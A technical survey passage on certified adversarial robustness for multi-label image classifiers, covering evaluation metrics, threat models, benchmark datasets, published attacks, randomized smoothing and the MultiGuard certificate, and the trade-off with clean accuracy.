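# Certified adversarial robustness for multi-label image classification and its cost to clean accuracy

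## Multi-label classification, adversarial examples and certificates

Multi-label image classification is the task of naming every object or attribute in a picture. An ordinary classifier assigns one label to a photograph of a kitchen, while a multi-label classifier should identify the person, the cup and the knife in it. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists disease diagnosis, autonomous driving and mobile robots among the task's uses.

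An attacker who alters a picture very slightly, or covers a small part of it, can make the neural networks that do this work miss objects that are plainly there or report objects that are not. Certified adversarial robustness is the attempt to prove limits on these errors. Such proofs exist, but the classifiers they apply to tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures, so any account of the guarantees has to include this loss of accuracy.

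### From scores to a set of labels

Given a list of c labels, the correct answer for an image is a string of c bits, with a 1 for each label that applies and a 0 for each that does not. A multi-label classifier maps each image to one of the 2^c possible strings. With 80 labels, there are more than 10^24 possible answers, compared with 80 for a classifier that picks a single label.

The network scores each label, and a separate rule turns the scores into a set of labels. The threshold rule keeps every label whose score reaches a preset value, often 0.5 when scores run from 0 to 1. The top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring labels, whatever their scores. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021) describe top-k in *TkML-AP* as a threshold that varies between images so that the set always has k labels.

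The choice between a threshold and top-k affects how an attacker can change the list of predicted labels. With a threshold, each label's inclusion depends only on its own score, so an attacker can empty the list or fill it. Top-k fixes the length of the list, so a false label can enter only by displacing another, and a true label can drop out even though its own score has not changed.

### Measuring a set of labels

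Suppose a classifier has six labels: person, cup, knife, chair, bowl and dog. A kitchen photograph shows all of these except a bowl and a dog.

| Rank | Label | Score | In the picture | Precision down to this rank | Recall down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | person | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | cup | 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | bowl | 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | knife | 0.40 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
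| 5 | chair | 0.30 | yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | dog | 0.05 | no | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts person, cup and bowl. Person and cup are true positives (TP), bowl is a false positive (FP), and knife and chair, which the classifier missed, are false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), which is 2/3 here. Recall is the share of true labels that the classifier predicted, TP/(TP + FN), which is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.57.

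Top-k with k = 3 gives the same set, but always predicting three labels limits both recall and precision. Even a perfect network cannot exceed a recall of 3/4 on an image with four true labels, or a precision of 1/3 on an image with one.

All of these figures change with the threshold. Average precision avoids this by using the whole ranking. It multiplies the precision at each rank by the rise in recall at that rank and sums the results. In the table, recall rises by 0.25 at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, so average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80), or 0.89. This is the area under the precision-recall curve.

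The term's meaning depends on what is being ranked. Wu and Zhou (2016), in *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures*, use it for a ranking of the labels within one image, as in the table. Zhu and colleagues use it for one label at a time. They rank all test images by their score for a label such as *knife*, compute the average precision of that ranking, and do the same for every other label. The mean over labels is mean average precision, the measure that most papers in the field report. *MuMIC* (2022) lists a further variant that ranks all image-label pairs together.

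Computing precision and recall over a whole test set requires a similar choice. Suppose a second picture shows only a dog and the classifier returns only *dog*. Micro-averaging adds up the counts before dividing. The two pictures together have three true positives, one false positive and two false negatives, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. Averaging picture by picture gives 0.83 and 0.75. Micro-averaged scores are influenced most by pictures with many labels and by common labels, whereas averaging label by label (macro-averaging) gives rare and frequent labels the same weight.

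To illustrate the difficulty, Wu and Zhou ask whether one image with three wrong labels is worse than three images with one wrong label each. Micro-averaging counts the two cases the same. Similar names can also refer to different metrics. Wu and Zhou's macro-F1 is the mean of the individual labels' F1 scores, while the per-class F1 of Zhu and colleagues is the harmonic mean of averaged precision and averaged recall, which generally gives a different number.

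### What an attacker may change, and to what end

An adversarial example is an altered image that stays close to the original and has the same true labels but receives a different prediction. The threat model defines "close" by stating exactly which alterations the attacker may make.

Two common threat models bound the size of a perturbation δ, the array of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values. One bounds the L2 norm of δ, which is its length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of what an L2 norm of 1.0 allows when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, it could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. The other threat model bounds the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. On the same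 0 to 255 scale, an L∞ bound of 8 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8.

Bounds in the two norms are hard to compare at a glance. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 steps gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 12. A proof that covers every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1.0 covers L∞ attacks on that picture only up to about two thirds of a step.

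In a patch attack, the attacker instead picks a region of limited size anywhere in the picture and fills it with any content, leaving the rest untouched. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) stress in *PatchDEMUX* that such an attack works physically, since an attacker can print a patch and put it in front of a camera. A patch covering 2% of the picture just described can have an L2 norm of up to about 55, far above an L2 bound of 1.0. A faint perturbation spread over the whole picture, meanwhile, is not a patch. A proof for either threat model therefore gives no guarantee under the other.

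The attacker also has more possible targets than with a single label. A single-label classifier with six classes can be wrong in five ways, while a multi-label classifier with six labels can be wrong in 63 ways. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack by two sets, the labels to flip and the labels to keep. Its example is a spammer who wants a filter to classify a spam image as harmless but still recognize it as scenery, so that it reaches users who like scenery. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that hide one label, hide all labels, add a chosen label or invert every label, and proposes one that makes the classifier report as many labels as possible. Hu and colleagues study attacks on a top-k classifier that replace the whole list with k false labels chosen by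 the attacker.

An attacker has to achieve the whole goal with one altered image, and the labels do not change independently, because networks learn which objects occur together. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a board, which is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and a skateboard on a street. Song and colleagues therefore warn that an attacker may not be able to reach several targets with the same image.

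A joint certificate lets a defender use the fact that an attacker must cause all the errors with a single image. A per-label certificate treats each label separately, as though the attacker could prepare a different image for each one.

### Tested and proven robustness

Most defences are evaluated by testing them against attacks. According to Cohen and colleagues, adversarial training was the most successful defence of this kind by 2019. Developers search for adversarial examples during training and add them to the training set, then attack the finished network and count how often it resists the attacks. This measures empirical robustness, which covers only the attacks that were tried, so a better attack may still succeed. Cohen and colleagues cite several published defences that later attackers broke.

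Certified robustness means there is a proof, called a certificate, that a stated property of the prediction holds for every alteration the threat model allows. A successful attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

Certification methods can be exact or conservative. An exact verifier takes a network, an image and a bound, and determines whether any perturbation within the bound changes the prediction. It is sound, meaning that it never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change, and complete, meaning that it certifies every prediction that no attacker could change. Conservative methods are sound but incomplete. They sometimes fail to certify a safe prediction, but they can handle larger networks. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations (the intermediate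 values a network computes), and that networks of that size could be verified only if they had been trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Making a network verifiable may therefore lower its accuracy, even though running the verifier does not.

A statistical certificate is not strictly sound, because it comes from random sampling and may be wrong, but the user caps the probability of error in advance. Cohen and colleagues allow at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image, so the expected number of false certificates over the 500 ImageNet images they certified is at most 0.5.

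### Randomized smoothing with a single label

The statistical certificate comes from randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier with a provable radius of stability. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often.

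To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as their candidate. They then run 100,000 new copies and compute from the votes a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives the candidate class. If p is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the class together with a radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the confidence the user has chosen, no perturbation of L2 norm below R changes the smoothed classifier's answer.

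If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. On the scale from 0 to 255, this radius covers a change of 163 to one pixel value, or of 16 to each of a hundred pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst case among all base classifiers that name the class on 90% of noisy copies. When the attacker shifts the image by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and some votes may change. Cohen and colleagues show that the class loses votes fastest when the base classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and one of norm 0.64 lowers it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Since this is the worst case, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for any perturbation smaller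 than 0.64. The bound is also tight, because beyond R there is always some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes. Certifying a larger radius would therefore require knowing more about the network than its votes.

The formula above assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one rival class. If the runner-up's probability is known to be at most q, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.02 in the same example, R rises from 0.64 to 0.83. Cohen and colleagues set q to 1 − p, which is simpler and never overstates the radius.

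Because the procedure relies on sampling, p stays a little below 1 even if all 100,000 copies agree, and the largest radius it can return is about 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which hides more of the picture. At σ = 0.5, the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of half the full range. A network that has only seen clean photographs may not recognize much through it, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy ones.

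Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Prediction without certification needs far fewer copies of the picture. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain by bringing the vote close to an even split, without changing the winner.

Single-label smoothing relies on the base classifier naming one class per noisy copy, so that the class probabilities add up to 1. If it names three labels per copy, the label probabilities add up to 3, and *person* and *cup* can both have a probability of 0.9. Single-label smoothing can still be applied, but *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) found that it gives weaker guarantees than the paper's own theorem, which certifies how many true labels stay in the predicted set together.

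### Two separate losses

Clean accuracy is performance on unaltered images, by whichever of the measures above a paper uses. A defended classifier falls short of an ideal one in two ways that are easy to confuse. The clean cost is the clean accuracy lost by replacing an undefended classifier with the defended one. The certified gap is the defended classifier's clean accuracy minus the accuracy it provably keeps under attack.

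Jacob and colleagues report both the loss of clean precision and the gap between clean and certified precision on MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 labels. Their undefended network has an average precision of 91.1 on unaltered images. Their defence against patches lowers this to 85.3, a loss of 5.9 points. The average precision they can prove against any single patch covering about 2% of the image is 44.9, which is 40.4 points below the defended network's clean score.

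The loss of clean accuracy affects ordinary images whether or not anyone attacks. The certified gap is harder to interpret, because part of it may be real weakness that a clever patch could exploit and part may be slack in the proof. Some of it is certainly slack in this case, since Jacob and colleagues obtain only 41.8 when they certify each label separately, but 44.9 for the same defended classifier when they use the fact that one patch cannot be in two places. How much of the remaining 40 points is also slack is an open question. They ran no attacks, on the ground that a proven lower bound makes them unnecessary, but only attacks could lower the upper bound.

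Cohen and colleagues report results on ImageNet, where each picture has one label. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier is right on 67% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 49% under perturbations of L2 norm up to 0.5. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy falls to 57%, and 37% of pictures are certified at a radius of 1.0. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy is 44%, and 12% are certified at a radius of 3.0. Clean accuracy here depends only on σ, so the noise level determines how much of it is lost. For a given σ, the gap between clean and certified accuracy depends on the chosen radius and cannot shrink as that radius grows.

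## The benchmark datasets and the attacks

ImageNet pictures have one label each, so researchers who study multi-label robustness mostly use the photo datasets PASCAL VOC, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. The number of labels per picture limits the scores a classifier can reach on these datasets, and two papers that name the same dataset do not always test on the same pictures.

### Three collections of photographs

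| Dataset | Possible labels | Pictures | Pictures for testing | Reported average per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20 | 9,963 | 4,952 (test set) | 2.5 |
| MS-COCO 2014 | 80 | about 163,000 | 40,504 (validation set) | 2.9 or 3.67 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 269,648 at first | 66,000 in one version | 2.4 |

These figures come from *MultiGuard*, apart from the 3.67 labels per MS-COCO picture, which is the average that Hu and colleagues give.

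PASCAL VOC 2007 is the smallest of the three, with 5,011 training and 4,952 test images. Several attack papers use VOC 2012, a later edition that also has 20 classes. Its organisers did not publish labels for the test images, so Song and colleagues tested on its 5,823 validation images.

The MS-COCO test images come without labels, so researchers report results on the validation set. Jacob and colleagues use all of it, while *MultiGuard* uses a random sample of 500 images from each dataset. The average of a 0 to 100% score over 500 images can have a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between results from different samples could easily be due to chance.

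NUS-WIDE consists of Flickr photographs hand-labeled with 81 visual concepts. Some of the original links no longer work, and each group tests on the version it has. The version in *MultiGuard* has 154,000 training and 66,000 test photographs. Liu and colleagues had 169,823 photographs and set aside a random fifth for testing. Their scores and those in *MultiGuard* therefore come from different test sets.

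### Labels per picture

*MultiGuard* reports an average of 2.5 "objects" per VOC 2007 picture but does not specify whether a picture of two dogs counts as one object or two. This matters for judging its results because its classifier always returns three labels on this dataset. Its precision can therefore be at most 83% if pictures average 2.5 distinct labels, or 47% if they average 1.4.

The paper's scores suggest that the lower number is right. For one picture, certified precision is the number of true labels proven to stay in the list, divided by three. Certified recall is the same number divided by the count of distinct true labels. At an L2 radius of 0.5, average certified precision is 31.3% and average certified recall is 66.4%. This precision implies that an average of 0.94 labels per picture are certain to stay, and 0.94 divided by 0.664 is 1.41. The result is the average number of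 distinct true labels per picture, weighted by certified recall. The paper's scores for an older certificate by Jia and colleagues, 24.3% and 51.6%, also give 1.41.

Hu and colleagues report 1.43 labels per picture for VOC 2012, so the figure of 2.5 is almost certainly a count of object instances. It could be a count of distinct labels only if pictures with many labels contributed almost nothing to certified recall. With 1.43 labels per picture, the certified precision of 31.3% is about two thirds of what a perfect classifier could reach when predicting three labels per picture.

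The two published averages for MS-COCO, 2.9 and 3.67 labels per image, have not been reconciled. *MultiGuard* predicts ten labels per image by default on both MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, so precision can be at most 29% or 37% on MS-COCO, depending on which average is used, and 24% on NUS-WIDE.

Attack experiments use simpler pictures than these averages suggest. Researchers usually attack only pictures that the classifier already labels correctly, and a classifier is more likely to get every label right when there are few of them. The pictures that Liu and colleagues attacked had an average of 1.29 labels on VOC 2007, 1.35 on NUS-WIDE and 1.64 on MS-COCO. Success rates from such experiments may not hold for crowded scenes.

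### Small objects and annotation errors

Many MS-COCO pictures contain objects that are small relative to the picture, which weakens guarantees against patches in particular. The defence of Jacob and colleagues masks parts of the picture, and they suspect that the masks hide small objects and make certification fail. Part of this loss is unavoidable. A square patch covering 2% of a 448 by 448 pixel picture has sides of about 63 pixels. An attacker can put it over any smaller object, and a classifier could then name the object only by guessing from its surroundings.

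Annotation errors can make a classifier look less robust than it is. If a photograph shows a cup that no annotator marked, a classifier that reports the cup gets a false positive, and a proof that *cup* stays in the prediction doesn't count. In a top-k list, the cup may also displace an annotated label. If annotators marked something that isn't there, a good classifier leaves the label out and loses recall on both clean and attacked images. The robustness papers treat the published annotations as correct, so these errors count as failures of the classifier. They should distort the measured loss of clean accuracy less, since the defended and undefended classifiers are scored against the same annotations.

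### Base classifiers and asymmetric loss

Most of the networks in these experiments began as single-label classifiers for ImageNet. A single-label network usually ends in a softmax layer, which makes the scores of all classes add up to 1. Researchers convert it by replacing this layer with a sigmoid layer, which gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, and continuing training on multi-label images. Song and colleagues did this with Inception v3, a convolutional network, and reached a mean average precision of 92.4% on VOC 2007. Hu and colleagues reached 93.4% on VOC 2012 with the same architecture and 86.7% on MS-COCO with ResNet50.

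Other designs model the relations between labels. ML-GCN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, represents the labels as nodes of a graph and passes information between labels that tend to occur together. Liu and colleagues compared it with ML-LIW, their reproduction of Song's Inception classifier. On MS-COCO, ML-GCN's micro-averaged F1 was 0.78 and ML-LIW's was 0.44. The certified defences mostly start from newer networks. Jacob and colleagues use a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles.

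How the network learns matters too. A picture has far fewer true labels than false ones, so with the ordinary training loss, binary cross-entropy, much of the training goes into lowering scores that are already low. This loss adds −log q for each true label and −log(1 − q) for each false one, where q is the label's score. A picture from MS-COCO with three true labels has 77 false ones. If all 80 labels have a score of 0.1, each true label adds 2.30 to the loss and each false label only 0.11, but the 77 false labels together add 8.1, more than the 6.9 from the three true labels.

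Ben-Baruch and colleagues designed the asymmetric loss to correct this. As *MultiGuard* states it, the loss for one picture is

L = −Σⱼ [ yⱼ (1 − qⱼ)^γ₊ log qⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) sⱼ^γ₋ log(1 − sⱼ) ], with sⱼ = max(qⱼ − m, 0).

Here yⱼ is 1 for a true label and 0 for a false one. The margin m removes false labels with very low scores from the loss, and the exponent γ₋ shrinks the contribution of the remaining false labels, especially those with low scores. The exponent γ₊ can likewise shrink the contribution of true labels that the network already scores highly. The usual setting is γ₋ = 4, m = 0.05 and γ₊ = 0, and this value of γ₊ leaves the loss for true labels unchanged.

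In the example, the 77 false labels now add about 0.00003 in total, while each missed true label still adds 2.30. A false label with a score of 0.9 adds 0.99, so the network still learns from confident mistakes. In 2022 *MultiGuard* described this loss as the state of the art on all three datasets and used it to train its base classifiers. The loss was meant to raise clean accuracy, and its formula does not refer to attacks. It helps a certified defence by raising the accuracy from which the defence starts.

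### Attacks on a chosen set of labels

The first attacks on these classifiers were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network and can compute how each pixel value affects each score. In 2018, Song and colleagues presented an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation δ that flips every label in one set and preserves every label in another. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so their most effective method for classifiers with a threshold, ML-CW, replaces the requirements with penalties. It minimizes the size of δ plus λ times the amount by which each label's score is on the wrong side of its threshold, and searches for a λ that balances the two.

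The goal of the first attack was to remove one true label, add one false label and keep the other 18. ML-CW made 95% of the desired changes on VOC 2007 and 98% on VOC 2012, and it altered fewer than 1% of the labels it was meant to keep. These percentages are shares of labels, so the share of pictures with at least one failure can be higher. If 5% of the changes failed and every picture required two, that share was between 5% and 10%.

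Inverting all 20 labels was harder. ML-CW made 45% of the changes on VOC 2007 but 95% on VOC 2012, even though the two datasets have the same number of classes and the classifiers were very similar. In a test on 100 pictures, ML-CW hid the label *person* in 93%, and in another test it added *sheep* to 92%. A second method, which works on the ranking of the labels, hid *person* in all 100 pictures.

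Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, limit the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm). As Liu and colleagues explain, the method treats the network as linear near the original picture, so each label gives one linear inequality that the perturbation δ must satisfy. A further variable z bounds the size of every entry of δ, and a standard solver finds the smallest z for which all the inequalities hold. The approximation is good only close to the original picture, which may be why the attack does badly when many labels have to change.

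Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how many labels each of nine attacks could make a classifier report, and their results fit this explanation. Against ML-GCN on MS-COCO, the linear program made the classifier report at least three labels in 50% of pictures, five in 16% and nine in 1%. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the direction each time added far more labels. Projected gradient descent, which pulls the picture back into the permitted range after every step, led to at least 33 labels in every picture and all 80 in 68% of them. A variant with momentum led to all 80 in every picture.

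The attacks were less effective against ML-LIW. None made it report all 80 MS-COCO labels, although ML-CW made it report at least 65 in every picture. ML-LIW was also much less accurate than the other classifier on clean pictures. This fits a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the two networks differ in architecture and training loss, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

All of these attacks start from a given set of labels. Yang and colleagues instead asked which set does the most damage. *MultiGuard* describes their problem as having two levels: an inner search for a perturbation that flips a given set, and an outer search over the possible sets. With 20 labels there are more than a million sets, so they use a random greedy search and accept an approximate answer. A certificate has to answer a similar question, because it must also hold for the label set that suits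 the attacker best. But a greedy search may miss the worst set and so overstate the classifier's robustness, whereas a valid certificate never overstates it.

### Attacks on a top-k list

An attacker must push a label below rank k to hide it from a top-k classifier. In 2021 Hu and colleagues designed an attack that penalizes the amount by which the highest true-label score exceeds the score of the label at rank k + 1. Once the penalty is zero, no true label remains in the top k. With k set to 3, 5 or 10, the attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures from VOC 2012 and on all pictures from MS-COCO. An older attack they adapted for comparison succeeded on 61% to 68% of the MS-COCO pictures and needed perturbations at least eleven times as large.

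An attack can count as successful here without achieving everything the method aims for. When an image has no more than k true labels, the attack succeeds as soon as one of them drops out of the list of predicted labels. *MultiGuard* certifies how many true labels remain in the list, so a classifier could fail nearly every such test and still keep most of the true labels.

The targeted version of the attack must fill the list with k false labels chosen in advance. The percentages of pictures on which it succeeded depend heavily on the choice:

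| False labels to insert | VOC 2012, k = 3 | VOC 2012, k = 10 | MS-COCO, k = 3 | MS-COCO, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 96.6 | 86.4 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Random | 89.8 | 76.4 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Lowest-scoring | 75.8 | 57.0 | 91.4 | 73.1 |

Hu and colleagues also computed a single perturbation from 3,000 MS-COCO pictures and added it to 1,000 others. It succeeded on 80% to 87% of them, depending on k, so an attacker can compute an effective perturbation before seeing the picture.

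Testing a defence against attacks designed for a different setting can make it look much stronger than it is. An attack built for lists of three labels succeeded on only 3.9% of MS-COCO pictures and 0.3% of VOC 2012 pictures when the classifier returned ten labels. The attack stops as soon as a true label drops just below third place, and a longer list still includes that label. The longer list protects only against an attacker who has the wrong k, since the success rate returned to 98% or more when the attacker knew that the list had ten labels.

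### Label relations and weaker attackers

An attacker who wants to change one label often changes others by accident. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) found that adding a penalty for changes to the other labels works poorly because the two goals pull the perturbation in nearly opposite directions. They describe a method that first extends the target to a consistent set of labels, so that an attacker who hides *dog* also hides *poodle*. It then projects the gradient for the target labels onto the direction orthogonal to the gradient for the rest, so a small enough step leaves the combined loss of the other labels unchanged. The method works with thousands of labels. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues use the correlations between labels to keep the perturbation small.

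A universal perturbation with chosen targets is harder to prepare, because the number of possible target sets grows exponentially with the number of labels. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) learn perturbations for individual labels and combine them as needed. If the perturbations for different labels are assumed to be independent, time and memory grow only linearly with the number of labels.

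Other recent work studies black-box attackers, who can submit pictures and see the output but don't know the network. *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* (2025) adapts single-label black-box attacks to multi-label classification. Most of these attacks hid all labels in more than 60% of cases on ML-GCN and more than 30% on ML-LIW, but they did badly when they had to invert every label. *GSBA^K* (2025) uses the classifier's scores to insert chosen labels into a top-k list, and tests this on 100 pictures from VOC 2012. In *Multilabel black box adversarial attacks only with predicted labels*, the attacker sees only the final set of labels, not the scores.

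An attacker with less knowledge of the model has a harder task, but a certificate covers every perturbation in its threat model, however the attacker found it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) attacks classifiers that detect several diseases at once. It alters X-rays with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and uses measures of visual similarity to assess how close they are to the originals. An altered image can look almost the same as the original but be far from it in L2 norm, and the alteration need not fit inside a patch, so the two main types of certificate may not cover it.

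### How large the perturbations are

The attacks above mostly used perturbations much larger than those the certificates cover, so their success rates are not the failure rates that a certificate has to prevent. When Song and colleagues flipped two labels with ML-CW, the typical change to a pixel value was about 2.4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an L2 norm of about 3.7 when values run from 0 to 1. The headline results of *MultiGuard* are for a radius of 0.5.

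Liu and colleagues allowed larger perturbations in some experiments. Their simplest attack takes one step that changes each pixel value by up to 0.3 of the full range. On their 448-by-448-pixel images, this can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm above 200. It was also their least successful attack on ML-GCN, so even a large perturbation has little effect if its direction is wrong.

Another of their attacks is much closer to what certificates cover. It takes a single step along the gradient, with an L2 norm of at most 1.0. Spread over the 602,112 values of such a picture, that is a typical change of a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. On VOC 2007, ML-GCN assigned two or more labels to 48% of the pictures after the attack. The pictures started with an average of 1.29 labels and at least one each, so at most 29% can have started with two or more. The attack must therefore have added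 a false label to at least 19% of the pictures.

This attack takes only one step, and an iterative attack within the same limit would probably do better. Even so, undefended multi-label classifiers fail under it, with perturbations as small as those in the certificates. A guarantee at a radius of 0.5 or 1.0 therefore excludes errors that undefended networks make, though the radius may look small next to the perturbations in most attack papers.

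### Defences without proofs

*MultiGuard* reports that Wu and colleagues applied adversarial training to multi-label classifiers. When images can have several labels, developers have to decide which labelling errors the adversarial training images should be designed to cause. A network trained on images altered to hide labels may have learned little about images altered to add them, and with 80 labels no training run can cover all combinations. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* uses a similar defence, adding its own altered X-rays to the training set.

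Adversarial training can also affect clean accuracy, because the network has to fit altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. A fair evaluation therefore needs scores for both the undefended and the defended network, each on clean and on attacked pictures. The defended network's score under attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because an attacker can rarely remove the label *knife* if the network rarely predicts it.

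*MultiGuard* reports that Melacci and colleagues used knowledge about how labels relate both to detect adversarial examples and to make the classifier more robust. Suppose every picture with a poodle must also contain a dog. An attack that hides *dog* but leaves *poodle* produces labels that break this rule, so the system can reject the picture as suspicious.

They then broke their own defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind. It looks for a false set of labels that satisfies the same rules. In the example, it would hide *dog* and *poodle* together. Mahmood and Elhamifar use consistent target sets in a similar way, so later attack methods may get past such checks without being designed to. The rules still restrict the attacker, who has to change more labels or choose different ones. The amount of protection depends on how many false but consistent sets the attacker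 can reach, and the defence includes no proof about that.

### Testing a defence that has a proof

Jacob and colleagues, by contrast, rely on their proof alone. They cite multi-label attacks that they do not run, including GAMA, a 2022 attack by Aich and colleagues that generates perturbations for scenes with several objects.

An attack would help measure how loose the certified bound is, although a failed attack would not strengthen the guarantee. Without an attack, the defended classifier's average precision on MS-COCO under the worst patch is known only to lie between the certified 44.9 and the clean 85.3.

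An attack on the defended classifier would narrow this range from above. If a patch attack brought average precision down to 50, the bound would be nearly tight, and better proofs could recover at most about five points. Developers would then have to improve the classifier itself. If the best attack only brought it down to 80, it would be unclear whether the proof was loose or the attack was weak. If several strong attacks all stopped near 80, a loose proof would be more likely, which would be a reason to work on the certification method.

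Most of the attacks described above target undefended networks and do not use patches. A useful test of a patch defence would optimize the content and position of a patch against the complete defended system, including its masks. Noise-based defences would also need attacks designed for them. *MultiGuard* reports only certified scores in its main-text experiments, and measuring how much these understate the smoothed classifier's robustness would require attacking it within the certified radius.

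Such tests can also reveal errors in the proof or the certification code. If even one permitted patch pushed performance on an image below its certified value, the proof or the code would have to be wrong.

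## MultiGuard: proving that several true labels survive noise-bounded attacks

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended randomized smoothing to classifiers that return the k most likely labels. They derived a perturbation radius within which no attacker can push a chosen label out of the list. In 2022, *MultiGuard* extended this approach to prove how many of an image's true labels stay in the list together.

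### One label in a list of k

In the 2019 setting, the base classifier assigns exactly one label to each noisy copy, so the label probabilities add up to 1. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest probabilities. To push a label out of this list, an attacker has to raise k other labels to at least the same probability. The label therefore stays in the list as long as its probability is higher than the kth-highest probability among the other labels.

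The proof needs limits on how far an attack can move a probability. The worst case that Cohen and colleagues found for a single class supplies them. Under a perturbation of L2 norm R, a probability that starts at p cannot fall below

lo(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

and cannot rise above

hi(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

The same limits apply to the total probability of a group of labels, because each noisy copy either receives a label from the group or doesn't.

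Jia and colleagues combine this with the fact that the weakest member of a group cannot exceed the group's average. They take the k rivals with the highest upper bounds on their probabilities. For each t from 1 to k, they add up the upper bounds of the t weakest of these rivals and call the sum Q_t. After the attack, these t labels have a total probability of at most hi(Q_t), so the weakest of them has at most hi(Q_t)/t. If p is a lower bound on the chosen label's probability, the label stays in the list whenever

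lo(p) > min over t of hi(Q_t)/t.

The certified radius is the value of R at which the two sides are equal. When k = 1, it equals the single-label radius. For larger k, the equation has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm finds R by binary search.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the chosen label has a probability of at least 0.5, and its three strongest rivals have at most 0.15 each. If the classifier returns one label, the certified radius is 0.26. If it returns three, the attacker has to raise all three rivals above the chosen label at once. This is harder because each noisy copy receives only one label, so the same copy can't count toward two rivals. The bound with t = 3 therefore gives a larger radius of 0.35.

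Jia and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be certified from the bounds on the probabilities alone, provided those bounds are consistent with probabilities that add up to 1. For any larger perturbation, some base classifier fits the same bounds but loses the label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, they certified at a radius of 0.5 that the correct class stays first for 46.6% of images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%.

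### Certifying true labels separately

The simplest way to use this certificate on a picture with several true labels is to compute a radius for each label and count those whose radius exceeds R. *MultiGuard* uses this count as its baseline. The count is valid but can be much too low.

The certificate for *person* treats every other label as a competitor, including *cup*. If a picture contains both and the classifier returns only one label, the noisy copies may divide about equally between them. Neither label then has a useful certified radius, because a tiny change to the picture could put the other one first. But an attacker who made that change would only replace one correct label with another.

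Like all per-label certificates, these also ignore the fact that the attacker has only one altered picture with which to remove both labels.

### Two list lengths

In *MultiGuard*, the base classifier predicts k' labels for each noisy copy of the image. The label probability of *cup* is the probability that *cup* is among these k' labels. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest label probabilities. By default, k' is 1 and k is 3 for VOC 2007, while k' is 3 and k is 10 for MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE.

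The label probabilities add up to k', so *person* and *cup* can both have probabilities close to 1 if k' is 2, but not if k' is 1, because each copy then gets only one label. The larger k' also lets an attacker who shifts the base classifier's answers put two false labels on each copy instead of one.

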